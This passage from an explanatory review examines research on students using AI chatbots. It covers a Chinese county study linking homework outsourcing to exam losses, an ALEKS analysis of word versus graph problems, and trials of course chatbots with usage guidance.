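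Study time may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Contractor and Reyes's two groups spent about the same amount of time on the task. Barcaui's students chose how long to study, and *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot sped up their initial learning. Students who finish sooner and then stop get less practice, so they may remember less six weeks later. The delay before the test could also matter, because a gain seen after one week may not last for six.

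## Students' own use of AI for homework

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the chatbot and decided when students could use it. At home, students choose their own tool and can keep using it for years. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines this kind of use with 30 months of school records from a county in central China. The records cover 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of the county's secondary students.

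The local education bureau provided scores from monthly closed-book exams, entrance exams and weekly homework. Students received and submitted their assignments on a digital platform, whose timestamps give a rough measure of how long each one took. In June 2025 the bureau also surveyed the students about generative AI. About 80 percent used it, up from almost none in 2022, and the most popular tools were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Users also reported the month they started.

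### Comparing changes

Nobody had assigned AI at random, so Strömberg and colleagues used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose students who started using AI in January fell 8 points on average, from 70 in December to 62 in June. Students who never used it fell 2 points, from 68 to 66, perhaps because the June exam was harder. A researcher would assume that the AI users would have lost 2 points even without AI, and would attribute the other 6 to AI.

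The AI users' 2-point lead in December doesn't bias the result, because the method compares only changes in scores. But the method relies on *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI, the adopters' scores would have changed by the same amount as those of students who never adopted it. If the January adopters were losing interest in school and would have dropped 5 points anyway, AI caused only 3 points of their drop, and the estimate of 6 is twice the true effect.

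Researchers cannot observe how adopters would have scored without AI, but they can check whether the two groups' scores moved together beforehand. In the Chinese county they did, and the average exam scores of future users and never-users differed by only about 0.2 percent during the ten months before adoption.

### Better homework and worse exams

The percentages below are relative to the average score of students who were not using AI. For homework and monthly exams, "established users" are students who had started using AI 6 to 10 months earlier. For entrance exams, they are students who had used AI for at least two years.

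| | Established users | Average across all adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | +11% |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Monthly exam scores | −20% | −13% |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | −7% |
| College entrance exam | −18% | −7% |

Established AI users spent about 45 minutes on each assignment, down from 64, and got better marks on their homework. Their monthly exam scores fell gradually for about six months and then leveled off.

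The entrance exam losses of 24 and 18 percent apply only to students who had started using AI by mid-2023, when few students in the county used it. Across everyone who had adopted AI by June 2025, the average loss was 7 percent on each exam. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the difference to what the exams cover, since a student who first used a chatbot in January 2025 had already learned most of the material without one.

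The entrance exam estimates are also less reliable than the monthly ones. Students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use an ordinary monthly exam as the "before" score and could not check for parallel trends. A simpler comparison, which adjusts for earlier scores and family background, gives an average loss of about 5 percent on both exams.

Losses on the monthly exams averaged 27 percent in social sciences, 22 percent in science and math, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. The top third of students lost 24 percent and the bottom third lost 16 percent. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 percent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. If AI caused the losses, they would be expected to rise with use in this way, though heavy users may also differ in how much they care about school.

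### How the researchers identified homework outsourcing

*Homework outsourcing* means having AI produce the answers to an assignment instead of working them out. Strömberg and colleagues inferred it from how long students took, since nobody observed them working. Students without AI almost never finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, so the researchers counted AI users who did as outsourcing. By this measure, 58 percent of all AI users outsourced their homework, as did 81 percent of those who had used AI for more than five months. The fastest students had very high homework scores, similar to those of chatbots on such problems, and very low exam scores.

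Half of those who had been users for more than five months finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing. In *The 50 Percent Problem*, Riley applies this figure to all students. That is too high, because many students in the county had been using AI for less time or not at all.

AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long. They scored higher on homework than those non-users, so they probably did use AI for it. They had been roughly average students before they adopted AI, so prior ability doesn't explain why their exam scores didn't suffer. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduced how long most users spent learning, without making each minute less productive. Judging by exam scores, it didn't make each minute more productive either.

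Requiring every student to spend an hour on homework might not restore their scores, because those who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with a chatbot. The lost study time also looks too small to explain the drop in scores. Users saved two to three hours a week out of 42 to 44 hours of class and homework, a cut of 5 or 6 percent, while their exam scores fell by 20 percent. The researchers suggest that homework is unusually effective practice, and that students who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork and learn less in class too. This is plausible, but the researchers' data are not a test of it.

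### Other explanations for the fall in scores

Students may turn to a chatbot just when something else, such as illness or trouble at home, makes them stop trying. Their scores would then have fallen even without the chatbot, and checking for parallel trends beforehand would not reveal the problem. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who move away for work, which is common in parts of China and harms their children's schoolwork.

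Strömberg and colleagues answer that falls this large almost never happened without AI. They found only five students whose average dropped by more than 20 percent over six months while they were not using AI. Most students did not yet use it in 2022 and 2023, so if family crises often caused such falls, the data should include many of them. It is also hard to believe that four in five students lost interest in school just as they discovered chatbots. Demombynes accepts that such shocks can't explain the whole loss and thinks they probably played a very minor part.

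The start dates are a bigger worry, because some students had to recall which month they started using AI nearly three years earlier. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with their chatbot, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if students had given dates too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported date, which did not happen. Dates too early would make the decline look more gradual than it was, without changing its final size.

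This answer doesn't explain the earliest reported start dates. One group in the analysis reported starting to use AI in October 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November. A few students may have found an earlier tool, but it is hard to see how it could have caused the estimated drop of about a quarter in their exam scores within five months. But if the dates are wrong, it is odd that the scores start falling right after them.

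Only about a fifth of the students never adopted AI, so they might have been unusual. In the available records, they look much like the adopters. The largest difference is that 12.5 percent of never-adopters had parents in knowledge-intensive work, compared with 16 percent of adopters. The records don't cover strictness at home, but it would bias the result only if it affected how students' scores changed over time.

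Strömberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a larger comparison group that included students who had not yet adopted AI. The estimated loss and its standard error both match the original to two decimal places. Different comparison groups would rarely give such closely matching results, so someone should recheck this test before relying on it.

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, notes that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers wrote and graded the monthly exams and may have changed them as AI spread. But established users also lost about 23 percent on county-wide exams, which had the same questions at every school.

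### The size of the loss

The 20 percent loss on monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which Demombynes calls extraordinarily large for education research. He compares it with the 0.31 SD gain found in a trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

The figure is high partly because it is based on each student's average across seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less between students than scores in a single subject do, because a student's strong and weak subjects partly cancel out. In math alone, the loss was 22 percent, or 0.84 standard deviations.

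Strömberg and colleagues call their result comparable to the 17 percent exam loss that Bastani and colleagues found with GPT Base. The percentages are similar, but the Turkish loss was only about 0.2 SD, so the Chinese loss in math is about four times as large in standard deviations. Months of outsourced homework could well do more damage than one practice session. But the Chinese result comes from a single county, and researchers would need to find similar losses elsewhere before treating 20 percent as typical.

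The loss also seems to have shrunk over time. Measured five months after students adopted AI, it was about 25 percent in early 2023 and about 16 percent in June 2025. The loss shrank in much the same way among students who started in October 2022, so the change isn't simply due to different students adopting AI later. The researchers suspect that students or teachers adapted. But the high early estimates come from the students whose start dates are hardest to believe, so the real decline may have been smaller.

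The loss per user shrank, but the county's total loss grew because many more students were using AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average monthly exam score across all students, including non-users, by 3.4 percent in the two school years to June 2024 and 9.9 percent by June 2025.

### Word problems and graph problems in ALEKS

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online math platform with more than four million users a year. It did not ask students about AI, so it did not depend on their memory of dates. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and has a commercial interest in how students study, though evidence that students skip the thinking on ALEKS is unlikely to help sell it.

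The researchers compared word problems with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students use AI to skip work, they should speed up on word problems but not on graph problems. This is another difference-in-differences comparison, with graph problems instead of students who never adopted AI as the comparison group.

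In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 26.9 percent in college and 31.3 percent in high school. It fell by 9 percent in middle school and did not detectably change in grade 5. Before ChatGPT, the older students' relative time on word problems had been rising slightly, so the fall does not continue an earlier trend. These averages include students who never used a chatbot, so if AI explains the fall, those who did use one probably saved even more time.

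ALEKS also runs a college placement test, which students take either supervised or unsupervised. Relative to graph problems, response times on word problems fell by 11.6 percent in unsupervised tests and did not change detectably in supervised ones. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

The evidence about what students learned is thinner, coming from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. The 95 percent interval is 2 to 44 percent, so the true loss could be negligible or large. Odds are the ratio of right to wrong answers, so a 25 percent fall from 2-to-1 to 1.5-to-1 would lower the share of correct answers from 67 percent to 60 percent. According to FutureEd's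 *From the Field*, students got about 60 percent of the word problems right after ChatGPT's release.

In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem instead rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use is likely to produce this reversal. The rise is good evidence that students use AI when nobody is watching, but it doesn't show why supervised scores fell. If students had become worse at reading, for example, they would do worse on supervised word problems than on graphs, but could still get answers from a chatbot when unsupervised. The researchers also didn't know which students had used AI while studying, so they couldn't check whether those were the students who later did badly.

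### Guidance on using a course chatbot

Many universities now offer course-specific chatbots, but access alone may not help. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) discusses a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities, so the tutor may have replaced other studying.

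Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested whether advice on how to use a chatbot makes a difference. He built a chatbot from ten semesters of materials for an econometrics course at a selective Chilean university and made it available to all the students. Before the midterm, he sent a randomly chosen third of them three emails encouraging its use. Among students who didn't get the emails, 51 percent had tried the chatbot, and the emails raised this share by 11 percentage points. The emailed group's midterm scores were only 0.05 SD higher, which could easily be due to chance.

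Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized the students again and emailed about half of them advice to treat the chatbot as a tutor that reasons step by step, ask it for practice questions and feedback, and verify its answers. These students scored 0.21 SD higher on the final than the control group, and their pass rate was about 12 percentage points above the control group's 65 percent. The business students' exam had open-response and multiple-choice parts, and their gain came from the open-response part. This fits the advice's emphasis on working through problems step by step.

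Some 95 percent of the control group already used AI to study, so the second experiment compared guided with unguided use, not AI with no AI. The true effects in the two experiments could also be similar, because their 95 percent intervals overlap, running from 0.02 to 0.41 SD for guidance and from −0.17 to 0.28 SD for encouragement. Students may have paid more attention to advice before the final than before the midterm, because they had to pass the course to enter the master's stage of their degree. A 13-year-old doing a routine worksheet has less reason to follow such advice.
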